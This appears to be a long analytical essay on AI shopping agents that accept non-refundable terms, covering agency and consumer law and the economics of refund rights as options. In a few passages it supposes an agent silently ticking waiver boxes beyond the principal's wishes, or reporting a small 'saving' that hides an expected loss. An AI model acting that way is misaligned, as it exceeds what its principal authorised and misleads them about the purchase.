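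It helps to ask whether buyers in the market usually accept such a waiver, and whether the agent could have made the purchase without one.

| Waiver | Do buyers usually accept it? | Could the agent have bought without it? | Does permission to buy cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the withdrawal right on a film the principal wants tonight | Yes | No | Very probably |
| Non-refundable rate for the room in Lyon | Often | Yes, for €30 more | Arguably |
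| Twelve-month minimum term, when the principal asked for "a streaming service" | Often | Yes, for €2 more a month | Arguably, but the case is weaker |
| €5 voucher for giving up all claims if the parcel is late | No | Yes | Probably not |

For the Lyon room, the hotel can argue that bargain-hunting travellers often choose such rates themselves, and that a buyer who sets a maximum price would presumably like to pay less. The traveller can answer that "at most €200" shows they were ready to pay €200, and that nobody asked them whether saving €30 was worth the risk. If the instruction said nothing more, a court would more likely than not hold the traveller to the booking, partly because the hotel did nothing wrong.

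An agent's authority to waive depends on what it could reasonably believe, given what it knew. An agent that finds "Lyon (to be confirmed)" in the traveller's calendar has much less reason to think the traveller wants a booking they can't cancel. The more of a person's email and diary an agent can read, the less it can rely on the literal wording of an instruction.

### Human agents who need explicit permission

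For some acts, a general permission isn't enough even for a human agent. Three American examples come close to the waiver problem.

A power of attorney is a document that lets someone else manage a person's affairs. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model statute that more than half of US states have enacted, an agent needs an express grant for certain acts even if the document gives the agent power to do everything the principal could do. These acts include making gifts, changing who will inherit an account, creating or revoking a trust, and waiving the principal's right to a survivor's benefit under a retirement plan. Under the Act, therefore, a general permission does not cover some waivers.

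But these acts can drain a person's savings or redirect an inheritance, often when the person can no longer check what the agent is doing. The same Act gives agents more freedom over everyday contracts. Under Section 203, an agent with authority over a subject can make contracts "on terms agreeable to the agent", and later cancel, release or modify them. A daughter who manages her father's finances under such a document could use that authority to book him a non-refundable room. The Act is therefore a good precedent for listing particular waivers that need explicit permission, but not for presuming that all waivers do.

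Lawyers are a closer parallel, because a settlement gives up a legal claim in exchange for something. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, the client decides whether to settle. In most states, hiring a lawyer to run a case doesn't by itself authorise the lawyer to end it. The lawyer can still make smaller concessions, such as giving the other side an extra week to file a document.

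In *Blanton v. Womancare* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a client wasn't bound by a binding arbitration agreement her lawyer had made without her consent. The homeowners in *Dye* were bound, although the same right was at stake. The clause in *Dye* came with the shingles that the roofers had been hired to install, whereas the lawyer in *Blanton* gave up a jury trial in a separate agreement that the lawsuit didn't require. An agent that swaps a €200 refund for €220 in hotel credit is more like the lawyer, since it makes a new bargain about a right the traveller already holds.

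The settlement rule doesn't always free the client, though. Georgia's courts, for example, generally enforce a settlement that a lawyer made without permission if the other side didn't know the lawyer's authority was limited, and leave the client to pursue the lawyer. The stakes also differ, since a settlement ends the whole dispute the lawyer was hired to handle, while a cancellation right is usually a minor part of a hotel booking.

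*Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017) came out of two nursing home admissions in Kentucky. A wife and a daughter, each holding a power of attorney, had signed arbitration agreements when their relatives moved in. After the relatives died, the families sued over the quality of care. Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to send the cases to arbitration, holding that an agent could waive the constitutional right to a jury trial only if the power of attorney explicitly authorized it.

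The US Supreme Court rejected that rule by seven votes to one. Federal law requires states to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts, and Kentucky had required special permission for the one waiver that defines an arbitration agreement. The Court didn't decide whether a general permission includes permission to waive important rights. When one of the cases went back to Kentucky, the state court read the wife's power of attorney in the ordinary way and found that it didn't cover the arbitration agreement.

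*Kindred* therefore leaves states free to adopt many rules about shopping agents. A state could require explicit permission before an agent gives up a right to cancel, as long as the rule didn't single out arbitration.

### When the agent is a program

An AI agent isn't legally an agent, because a machine or computer program can't be one even when it serves as a go-between (Kleinberger 2011). *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that agency normally requires both sides to consent and bots can't. On that view a bot is a tool, but the paper adds that the bot's activity would bind whoever deploys it even if courts did recognise it as an agent.

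Treating an AI agent as a tool can leave the principal worse off. A human agent who exceeds their authority may fail to bind the principal. But a tool has no authority to exceed, so whatever it does may count as the user's own act, like a typing error on an order form.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has enacted, programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The traveller therefore couldn't deny that a contract exists merely because they never read the no-refund term.

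Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. The shopper can avoid the contract if, on learning of the error, they promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and haven't used or benefited from them. The seller can't exclude this right in its terms.

The section is a poor fit for agent purchases, however. It covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with someone else's program, but here the traveller's own program dealt with the hotel's website. An agent that picked the cheaper rate on purpose arguably made no error. Most booking sites also show a summary before payment, which gives the buyer the chance to correct mistakes, and an agent that clicks through the summary in half a second has probably used up that chance. The traveller is then left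 with only the general law of mistake, which applies under narrow conditions.

Internationally, the main text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *The Role of Soft Law in Digital Regulation*, lists its three concerns as recognising automated contracts, attributing actions to someone, and allocating the risk of errors and unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

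A hotel should see that something had gone wrong if an agent booked 400 rooms for one traveller, but it would have no such warning if the agent booked one room at a non-refundable rate. The commission also meant the Model Law mainly for trade between businesses, so it would do little for a consumer with an unwanted booking.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

The most detailed proposal for consumers comes from the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts model laws. Its 2023 *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* starts from the strict principle that whatever a digital assistant does counts as the consumer's act, even if nobody anticipated it. If the assistant malfunctions, the consumer's claim is mainly against the assistant's provider rather than the shop.

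In exchange, the consumer would be able to set and review the criteria the assistant uses, switch it off, and approve or stop a contract before it became binding. ELI preferred a right to object over a requirement to approve, because having to approve every purchase would defeat the purpose of automation. For example, an app might notify the traveller that it is about to book a room and allow a short time to stop it.

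ELI also considered giving consumers a grace period after an assistant makes a contract, but decided against it because it would often overlap with the 14-day right of withdrawal. For purchases without that right, it suggested reviewing the list of exceptions. That doesn't help the traveller in Lyon while the hotel exception remains. Their only protection would be the chance to object beforehand, which would be useful only if the notification mentioned the refund terms.

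The European Law Institute (ELI) adopted its final rules, 25 articles with commentary, in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). They are more lenient toward consumers than the interim report. According to ELI's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected of it. Article 6 requires suppliers to build in confirmation or a chance to object, or to let consumers opt out entirely.

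At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders, who can't foresee when a customer's assistant will misbehave. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some provisions went too far and could hold back innovation. Twigg-Flesner, however, recommends the rules as a template for Britain in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped draft them.

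Even if a country enacted Article 22, the Lyon booking would probably stand, because most people wouldn't call picking a common discount rate within the budget a malfunction. The UNCITRAL and ELI texts protect users against freak results, but users mostly bear the consequences of ordinary bad bargains themselves.

### Consent that the law wants from the consumer

Some acts can't be delegated, and under the Restatement, an agent's performance of such an act doesn't count as the principal's. EU law requires consumers to acknowledge their duty to pay. That acknowledgement may be non-delegable, in which case a person would have to confirm each order separately, but Busch leaves the question open.

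A lot of money could depend on the answer, because a consumer who hasn't properly acknowledged the obligation to pay isn't bound by the order. In the *Fuhrmann-2* case of 2022, a customer reserved four double rooms through Booking.com, didn't turn up, and received a bill for €2,240. The final button said only "complete booking" in German. The EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button determine whether the acknowledgement is sufficient, and left the German court to decide whether these words were.

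If an agent's click can't count as the consumer's acknowledgement, the traveller could get out of the €170 booking in the same way, even though hotel rooms carry no right of withdrawal. A principal could then let an agent make bookings and disown the ones that turned out badly. Courts may be reluctant to allow this when the principal chose to use an agent.

If an agent's tick in the waiver box for a film or downloadable course doesn't count, the seller may go unpaid. Cautious sellers may therefore block agents or insist that a person tick the box.

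Busch wants legislators to consider clarifying that an agent can give the acknowledgement. That seems sensible for the duty to pay, since anyone who sends an agent shopping knows it will spend money. A waiver is different because the tick box is there to make the buyer notice that they are losing a right, and an agent that ticks it silently defeats that purpose. Busch also suggests requiring fresh human confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. Lawmakers could extend this idea to waivers, though people asked to confirm every film would soon approve without reading.

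### What the agent should tell the principal

A contract can bind the principal even if it is a bad result, and an agent can get a good result without having had permission. If the traveller had insisted on a refundable room, but the agent booked the non-refundable one for €170 and the trip went ahead as planned, the traveller would be €30 better off and still entitled to complain. The law on human agents deals with such complaints through the duties an agent owes the principal, which are separate from the rules on who can enforce the contract.

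Under the Restatement, a human agent must stay within their actual authority and make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts they would want to know. A travel agent who booked the €170 room without mentioning the refund terms may well have failed in the second duty. If the client then had to cancel, and would have paid for flexibility if asked, the client lost €170 because the agent didn't mention the terms.

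Agents must also be loyal, which includes not taking benefits from the other side unless the principal agrees after learning the material facts. A provider that earns commission only on bookings that aren't cancelled, for example, has a reason to prefer the non-refundable rate. Busch notes that consumers usually can't see how an agent makes its decisions, so a commercial bias would be hard to detect, and suggests duties of "loyalty by design". Article 12 of the ELI rules also deals with such conflicts.

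Software can't owe duties, so any duty to inform has to fall on the company that provides it. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee. It says they should train agents to respect cancellation rights, obtain any consent the law requires, and avoid misleading customers by omission. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance has no statutory basis, as the law firm Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) points out, but it shows how the regulator intends to enforce the law.

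The regulator was thinking mainly of agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as a shop's refund bot. Its example closest to a shopping agent is a service that finds the cheapest deals and must disclose important limits on its results. The guidance doesn't cover what a shopper's own agent may agree to on the shopper's behalf.

CMS's *AI shopping agents*, an analysis by another law firm, applies British law to these agents. When an agent shows a product with its price and asks whether to buy it, the provider must also show certain information, including any right to withdraw or cancel. Omitting this information may break the law even if nobody is harmed. On this reading, an approval screen that shows the item, seller and total but nothing about cancellation would be risky for a company serving British shoppers.

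But the duty concerns rights that exist, so it may not require an agent to point out that a hotel room comes without a right to reconsider. A provider could mention the 14 days on a lamp, where the principal would keep the right anyway, and say nothing about the room, where the warning matters most. The omission might still be misleading, depending on the circumstances.

CMS is much less sure about agents that buy without a final approval. The existing rules assume that a person reviews the order, but regulators might accept the shop giving the required information to the agent instead. That would be close to *Dye*, where notice to the roofers counted as notice to the homeowners. ELI's interim report more cautiously proposed that the consumer receive the seller's mandatory information at the same time as the assistant. Anything else the assistant found would count against the consumer only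 if they could look it up, for instance in a log.

ELI's version is fairer to the principal, but a log doesn't warn a principal who doesn't open it. The agent shouldn't ask about everything either, since an agent that confirmed every action could frustrate its users, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes. For the Lyon room, one line would be enough: "€170, no refund if you cancel; €200 with free cancellation." If the agent sends it before booking, the traveller can choose. If the agent sends it afterwards, it helps only if there is still time to undo the purchase, as with Amazon's 24-hour cancellation period.

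## What a right to reconsider is worth

The traveller in Lyon can save €30 by giving up free cancellation. Whether that is a good deal depends mostly on how likely they are to cancel and what they would get back, and an agent could easily calculate this before every booking. Economists developed the ideas behind this calculation in the 1960s and 1970s, largely while arguing about whether to preserve parks and forests.

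### Option value and quasi-option value

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, described a private park with giant sequoias that loses money even though the owner charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay. Ordinarily, that loss would mean the park should close, but its revenue leaves out people who might want to visit one day. They would pay to keep that possibility, including some who will never go, and the owner has no way to charge them. Economists call this willingness to pay option value. Weisbrod expected it to matter most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that are very expensive to restore once they are gone.

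Other economists doubted that this was a separate value. Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning the ordinary gain buyers get when something is worth more to them than its price. Lindsay defended Weisbrod and compared option value to an insurance premium. Reiling and Anderson (1980) review the dispute in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* and side with Weisbrod on most points, but add the condition that the thing must have no good substitute.

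Environmental economists later settled on a narrower definition of option value. Suppose a person has an even chance of wanting to visit the park, and a visit would be worth €40 more to them than the ticket. Their average gain is €20. If they would pay €23 today to be sure the park stays open, the extra €3 is their option value. It comes from their attitude to risk, and it can be negative. Someone who would skip the visit only if they lost their job might offer less than €20, because they would be paying for the park even in the year they lost their job and most needed the money.

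Quasi-option value is the value of being able to use information that arrives later. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Only a person who has not yet done something irreversible can benefit from this value. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, and it can't be negative, because a person can ignore useless information.

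*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with two periods, illustrated here with invented numbers. A government can develop a valley now, develop it in ten years, or leave it alone, and it can't undo development. Developing now yields 100 in each period. Preserving the valley yields 60 in the first period. In the second, the preserved valley is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, and the government will find out which before it decides again.

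A government that ignores the coming information will compare averages. Developing the valley now yields 200. Preserving it now yields 60, plus an average of 100 in the second period whatever the government plans to do then, for a total of 160. That government will develop. But a government that preserves the valley now can wait to see what it is worth. If it is worth 200, the government keeps it, and if it is worth nothing, the government develops it and gets 100. The second period then averages 150, which brings the total to 210, more than developing now yields. The quasi-option value is 50, the difference between preserving with the information (210) and preserving without it (160).

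The irreversible choice therefore has to clear a higher hurdle. Without the information, developing now is worthwhile if it yields more than 60 in the first period. With the information on its way, it has to yield more than 110. In symbols, if P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for an average weighted by probability, the difference is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

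The value of a right to reconsider is never negative, because choosing the better option after the news arrives is at least as good as choosing beforehand the one that is better on average. The value is zero if the news couldn't change the decision. If the preserved valley had been certain to be worth at least 120, for example, the government would have preserved it whatever the news.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the three ingredients of that value. Estimates of its size vary a lot. The chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people wanted compensation for committing now instead of after another year of learning, and the amount was more than 75% of what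 they would pay on average.

Many writers have since dropped the "quasi", so "option value" now often means what the freedom to choose later adds to the expected worth of a decision made now. Fisher argues that business economists mean the same thing by the value of postponing an investment. A reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, objects that postponing can pay even when nobody learns anything. If the hotel in Lyon collects the €170 rate immediately but the flexible €200 rate on arrival, even a traveller who is certain to go can keep their money for another month by choosing the flexible rate.

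Unlike the government, a shopper can usually buy now and undo the purchase later at some cost. *Real Options and the WTP/WTA Disparity* (Zhao and Kling, 1998) models a buyer who can either wait for better information or buy immediately and return the item for a fee. The buyer will pay less today if they are patient, expect informative news, or face a high return fee. A cheap return lets the buyer have the item while learning about it. Free cancellation likewise lets the traveller hold the room while finding out whether they are going to Lyon.

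### The refund as an option to sell back

A right to a refund is a right to sell a purchase back to the seller at a fixed price. (In finance this is a put option.) Its worth depends on three quantities:

- r is the refund.
- h is the trouble of returning or cancelling, in money, including postage, time and annoyance.
- V is what the purchase turns out to be worth to the principal, which they don't know when they order.

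A principal who can't return the purchase ends up with V. A principal who can return it gets V or r − h, whichever is larger. The right therefore gains them r − h − V when that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Averaged over everything V might turn out to be, the right is worth

E[max(r − h − V, 0)]

Let p be the price of the flexible offer and d the discount for giving up the refund. On average, the flexible offer leaves the principal with E[max(V, r − h)] − p, and the non-refundable offer leaves them with E[V] − p + d. The principal should therefore take the non-refundable offer only if d exceeds E[max(V, r − h)] − E[V] = E[max(r − h − V, 0)], which is the value of the right to reconsider.

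Suppose an agent can buy its principal a pair of boots for €100, and returning them would cost €10 in postage and time. There is a 60% chance that the boots fit and are worth €120 to the principal, a 25% chance that they pinch a little and are worth €70, and a 15% chance that the principal can't wear them at all. If they fit, the principal keeps them. If they pinch, returning them gains €20, because the principal gets back €90, after return costs, for boots worth €70. If they are unwearable, returning them gains €90. The right to return them is worth 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 90, or €18.50, so a "final sale" price is a better deal only if it is below €81.50.

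An agent that worked only with averages would greatly undervalue the right to return the boots. The boots are worth €89.50 on average, and the principal would have €90 after returning them, so the right would appear to be worth only 50 cents. The agent would then accept a final-sale price of €95. The government that developed the valley after comparing averages made the same mistake.

A purchase can also lose value because something cheaper turns up. If, a week before the trip, the price of the same room in Lyon has fallen to €150, a traveller with free cancellation can book it again and cancel the first booking, saving €45 after counting €5 for the trouble. In *Sticky Price for Declining Risk?* (2021), Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia mention that hotel guests who watch prices could do this, since the same room is usually still available. Few people check hotel prices every day for a month, but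 an agent easily can, so free cancellation may be worth more to someone who has an agent.

The formula assumes that the principal wants the purchase at either price, and it leaves out risk aversion. It also never gives the right a negative value, although some people are happier without the option to change their minds.

### The hotel room, with numbers

The refund for the room in Lyon is €200, and the trouble of cancelling is equivalent to, say, €5. Assume that the room is worth nothing to a traveller who can't use it, and more than €195 to one who can. The right to cancel is then worth €195 multiplied by the chance that the traveller won't be able to use the room. The non-refundable room is €30 cheaper, so the refundable one is the better choice only if that chance is above about 15.4% (30/195).

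The probabilities in the following table are made up, but they show how easily the answer can change.

| What the agent takes into account | Chance the room is no use | Value of the right | Better rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance that plans change | 10% | €19.50 | €170, non-refundable |
| Also an 8% chance that the agent booked wrongly | 17.2% | €33.54 | €200, refundable |
| Also that the traveller would remember to cancel only 80% of the time | 17.2% | €26.83 | €170, non-refundable |
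| The same, but the agent watches the deadline itself | 17.2% | €33.54 | €200, refundable |

The room is useful only if plans hold and the agent booked correctly. Assuming the two problems are independent, the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.92, or 82.8%, which leaves a 17.2% chance that the room is not useful.

A 10% chance of cancelling is plausible for a trip next month. Lacetera and colleagues cite a study of nine hotels in a Finnish chain, where guests cancelled 2.9% of bookings made one to four days ahead and 11% of those made 10 to 24 days ahead. For flights, Scott (2022), in *Pricing Dynamics and Screening Mechanisms*, found cancellation rates between 4.58% and 14.44% across an airline's flight segments. But these are averages, and an individual traveller can be far from them. Someone going to a daughter's wedding might have a 2% chance of cancelling, and someone whose client hasn't confirmed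 the meeting might have a 40% chance. The easiest way for an agent to find out is often to ask the traveller.

The 8% for agent error is a guess. It is much lower than the failure rate in the Visa test, where 57% of shopping trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, but those agents were choosing televisions and laptops from vague requests, and some of them only made suggestions. A person who sees the hotel's name and dates before approving will also catch some mistakes. The rate matters because, if the chance that plans change is 10%, the refundable room becomes the better choice once the agent gets about 6% of its bookings wrong.

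The possibility of agent error therefore adds its own value to free cancellation, about €14 in the table. A traveller who books for themselves, and rarely gets the date or city wrong, could sensibly take the €170 room even though their agent should not. An agent can make this choice correctly only if it has a realistic estimate of its own mistakes, and a company selling an agent has little incentive to build in a pessimistic one.

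The right only helps with errors that the principal notices in time. If the traveller would spot only half of the agent's mistakes before the deadline, the effective error rate falls to 4%, the combined chance to 13.6% and the value of the right to €26.52, so the cheaper room is again the better choice. A confirmation that gives the dates, the address and the cancellation deadline therefore makes the refund right worth more than "All booked!" does.

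The chance of forgetting to cancel also lowers the value of the right. With a 17.2% chance of needing to cancel, the extra €30 is worth paying only if the traveller would remember to do so at least about 89% of the time. How often people use such rights would have to be measured, but an agent can remove most of this problem by setting itself a reminder and messaging the traveller before the deadline.

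The agent could also wait. If there is a 10% chance that plans change, and the traveller will know in two weeks, the agent can book at the non-refundable rate then, and the traveller pays nothing if the trip is off. Ignoring agent error, this beats booking the €170 room today as long as the later price is below about €189 and the hotel still has rooms. In the data of Lacetera and colleagues, average hotel prices changed little as the date approached, so waiting looks fairly safe. But their data can't include the price of a room that has sold out, so the average misses the risk that Lyon is full and the traveller has to sleep in Villefranche.

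### What shoppers would pay for the option to return clothes

The best field estimate of what a right to reconsider is worth comes from clothing sales. In *The Option Value of Returns*, Anderson, Hansen and Simester (2009) studied 987 customers of an American mail-order clothing company over 126 months. Each customer had bought women's tops, men's tops and women's shoes. The company let customers return anything at any time, with a small postage charge for returns by mail.

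The company hadn't changed its policy significantly during those ten years, so the researchers couldn't compare sales with and without returns. Instead, they modeled each customer's decisions. In the model, a customer first decides whether to order, knowing the price but not how well the item will suit them. After it arrives, they find out and either keep it or send it back, which takes money and effort. The researchers assumed that this burden was the same for a given customer whether they returned a shirt or a pair of shoes. Differences in return rates between categories then showed how uncertain customers were about each one. The researchers then calculated how much lower the price would have to be for customers to be as happy without the right to return.

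| | Average price | Share of orders returned | Value of the return option | As a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shoes | $51 | 29% | $15.81 | 31% |
| Women's tops | $25 | 23% | $5.00 | 20% |
| Men's tops | $29 | 14% | $3.19 | 11% |

Anderson and colleagues estimate that the option also raised sales, after subtracting returns, by 53% for women's shoes, 16% for women's tops and 9% for men's tops. The boots example shows why, since paying €100 for boots that are worth €89.50 on average makes sense only if the buyer can send them back.

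These are model estimates and not the results of an experiment in which some customers lost the right to return. The dollar amounts depend on how customers reacted to promotions, which the researchers used as a measure of price sensitivity. The figure for shoes also looks a bit high. Customers returned 29% of orders at an average price of $51, which comes to about $15 in refunds per order, and by the refund formula the right can't be worth more than that unless unsuitable shoes are worse than no shoes. (Part of the explanation may be that the estimate also covers months in which customers didn't order, when they were presumably less keen.)

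Still, when the researchers tested the model on 100 customers they had left out, it predicted reasonably well how much those customers ordered and returned on average, though it missed some of the month-to-month swings in returns. The ranking also fits shops' return policies. In a sample of 112 online retailers, shoe shops gave customers an average of 45 days to return items, compared with 22 days at women's clothing shops and 24 at men's.

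A fixed threshold such as "accept final sale if it saves at least 15%" would therefore serve these customers badly, because it would be roughly right for a man's shirt but much too low for a pair of women's shoes. The value of the right to return an item also varied a lot between customers, partly because some find returns more of a nuisance. An agent that prints the label and books the collection makes returns easier, which increases the value of the right, so the agent should require a larger discount before giving it up.

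### How sellers price finality

So far the €30 discount has been a given. The hotel chose it, however, and economists have several explanations for how sellers choose.

On the simplest view, a return policy is insurance. A buyer who can't return an unsuitable purchase bears the whole loss, while a shop that sells thousands of items can spread such losses over all its customers. According to Anderson and colleagues, a 1996 paper by Che showed that sharing risk this way can make society better off if buyers are risk-averse. The shop can charge more because the customer risks less. On this view, a customer who accepts a non-refundable discount saves the premium by giving up the insurance.

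Risk aversion explains little of what flexibility is worth for a single hotel night. Lacetera and colleagues calculated that a traveller with ordinary risk aversion and a 3% chance of cancelling would pay €7.59 for flexibility at a four-star hotel, about nine cents more than a traveller indifferent to risk. The insurance is worth considerably more for a €6,000 family holiday, or to a principal with €200 in the bank.

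A second explanation is that refund terms help a seller sort its customers. Courty and Li (1998), in *Sequential Screening*, describe an airline with two kinds of customer. Leisure travellers value a ticket at $600 for certain. Business travellers have an even chance of their meeting going ahead, and value a ticket at $1,000 if it does and at nothing if it doesn't.

Imagine 50 of each. If the airline waits until everybody knows their plans, its best price is $600. It sells 75 tickets and takes $45,000. Now it offers two tickets in advance, one for $600 with no refund and one for $1,000 with a full refund. The leisure travellers take the first. The business travellers take the second, because paying $600 for an even chance of a $1,000 trip would lose them $100 on average. Half of them later claim their refund, and the airline takes $55,000. (Courty and Li put the gain at a third, but that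 leaves out the business travellers who end up not flying.)

The refund formula sorts travellers the same way. For a business traveller, the right to a $1,000 refund is worth $500, more than the $400 discount. For a leisure traveller, it is worth $400, because they could get $1,000 back for a ticket worth $600 to them. They are therefore indifferent, and the airline needs to cut the price by only one more dollar for them to give up the right.

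The $400 gap in this example depends on what business travellers will pay, not on what refunds cost the airline. Similarly, the €30 discount in Lyon may be poor evidence of how often guests cancel or how hard it is to fill an empty room, so an agent shouldn't treat it as the market's estimate of the risk.

Sorting also relies on customers knowing which kind of traveller they are. An agent that always takes the cheapest ticket will buy the leisure ticket for a business traveller, who then loses $600 half the time. The airline offered a suitable ticket and didn't trick anyone, but the agent chose the wrong one.

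A third explanation is that a generous right to cancel makes a seller's advice more believable. Inderst and Ottaviani (2013), in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms and the Role of Consumer Protection*, study markets in which the seller advises customers on whether a product suits them. Sensible customers discount this advice because the seller would like to recommend the product to everyone. If they can cancel on generous terms, a seller who talks them into unsuitable purchases will have to take the products back.

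For example, a shop earns €40 on a television that the customer keeps and loses €30 on one that comes back. A customer asks whether it is good for gaming. The shop knows that it isn't, and that a disappointed gamer would return it 70% of the time. If the customer can return it, saying yes costs the shop €9 on average. If the sale is final, saying yes earns €40 every time. The customer therefore has good reason to trust the answer when returns are allowed, and very little when the sale is final.

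The result reverses when customers believe whatever they hear. Inderst and Ottaviani show that sellers then prefer unfavourable cancellation terms, because these let them profit from the exaggerated hopes they have raised. A legal minimum standard helps in that case, which is another argument for mandatory withdrawal rights. An agent that takes product descriptions at face value is this kind of customer, and it should be more suspicious of a glowing description when the sale is final.

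Generous refunds have drawbacks too. An earlier version of the paper, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), found that even wary customers buy too much and return too much. If the boots pinch and are worth €70 to the principal, the principal sends them back to get €90. The shop may be able to resell them for only €50, so the return destroys €20 of value on top of the €10 it costs to send them. Both sides would do better if the shop paid the principal €25 to keep the boots. Some retailers make offers like this, and an agent handling a return should be allowed to pass them on.

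### Fair discounts and inattentive buyers

A discount for giving up the right to cancel is fair if the buyer would still accept it after seeing both prices and briefly considering how likely they are to cancel. It needn't match what cancellations cost the seller. The wedding guest with a 2% chance of cancelling saves €30 by giving up a right worth €3.90, and the hotel's reason for the offer doesn't matter to them. A discount exploits inattention if it attracts people mainly because they haven't noticed the terms or have badly misjudged the odds.

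Changes in the price gap over time give some evidence about which is more common. Flexibility should lose value as a trip approaches, because travellers learn whether they are going. Escobari and Jindapon, in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, found that the gap between refundable and non-refundable US fares shrinks as departure nears, as one would expect if airlines were sorting customers who understand their own plans.

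Hotels behave differently. Lacetera and colleagues collected about seven million room offers from 2,030 chain hotels in France and Britain on Booking.com, for stays between October 2017 and January 2018. Even two days before arrival, the extra charge for free cancellation still made up about 10% to 15% of the refundable rate. Inertia doesn't seem to explain this, because hotels often changed both the refundable and non-refundable rates while keeping the gap between them the same. Better-managed hotels did it too.

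Their preferred explanation is that some guests overestimate the chance of having to cancel. In the standard formula they use for this bias, people treat a 3% chance as about 10%. That would raise what a four-star guest pays for flexibility from €7.59 to about €25, close to the lowest gap they observed at French four-star hotels. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data contain hotels' posted prices, not guests' choices. A late cancellation also leaves the hotel less time to refill the room, and their model, in which an extra guest costs the hotel nothing, omits this.

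If they are right, the people hotels exploit are often those who buy the flexible rate. An agent that always chose free cancellation to be careful would regularly overpay. With a 3% chance of cancelling, the right to a €200 refund is worth €5.85, and the traveller in Lyon would be paying €30 for it.

Even then, offering two rates doesn't always leave the overpaying guests worse off. If the hotel would otherwise charge everyone a low price, the two rates make anxious guests pay more. But if it would otherwise set one high price and turn away guests with less money, the two rates bring those guests in, and anxious guests may also pay less than the high price. A guest can't tell from a booking page which pricing the hotel would otherwise use.

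Inattention to the terms is the simpler problem, and agents could make it worse. Attentive guests will give up free cancellation only for a decent discount, but an agent that sorts by price will give it up for any discount. If enough bookings came through such agents, the hotel could cut the discount from €30 to €3 and still sell them the non-refundable room. The agent would report a saving of €3, but a traveller with a 10% chance of cancelling would lose €16.50 on average with each booking.

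## How people value and use the chance to change their minds

The refund formula gives the value of a right to cancel for someone who cancels whenever doing so would leave them better off. Real people do this less reliably. Researchers have studied what people give up before a purchase for the chance to change their minds, whether they use that chance during the cancellation period, and how much they say they like what they ended up with.

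The same person may value the chance to change their mind, fail to use it, and be less satisfied because they had it. A traveller may gladly pay €30 extra for free cancellation and then forget to cancel when a trip falls through. On trips that do go ahead, the same traveller may like the hotel a little less for having been free to switch. An agent that tries to serve its principal has to know whether it is looking at what the principal will pay for, what they use, or what leaves them satisfied.

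### What people give up to keep a choice open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every click paid a few cents. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used up one click without paying anything. In one version, all three doors stayed available. In the other, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere, and it vanished for good after 15 clicks in a row elsewhere. Clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

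Every room in the first experiment paid 3¢ a click on average, so the best plan was to pick one and stay there. The 157 players changed rooms about 7 times when the doors were permanent and about 17 times when the doors could vanish. Switching cost the first group 8% of their possible earnings and the second group 14%.

Some of that switching was sensible, because the players had to find out what the rooms paid. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, later built a variant of the game and treated it as a problem of balancing learning about the options against earning from them. But Shin and Ariely had already tried to remove the need to learn in their second experiment, with 105 new players. They let some practise first and told others that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less than uninformed players, but the threat of a vanishing door still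 made them switch more.

A third experiment charged some players 3¢ for each switch, and the effect persisted there too. Shin and Ariely list the average payoff in that experiment as 10¢ a click, so the fee seems to have raised the cost of switching by less than a third, although they describe it as doubling the cost.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to refunds. Shin and Ariely let some of the 91 players bring back a vanished door for free. A player who cared only about flexibility could let doors disappear and restore one when needed. But these players still switched about 10 times, close to the 13 for players who lost doors permanently and well above the 6 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mostly dislike watching an option disappear, whether or not they have a use for it.

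The basic effect appeared in all four experiments and in a smaller repeat with 35 people. However, all of these came from the same laboratory, and the participants were recruited around a campus and played for a few dollars. From the second experiment on, each group had only about 20 players, which is enough to show a large difference but can't rule out that practice or a fee changes it.

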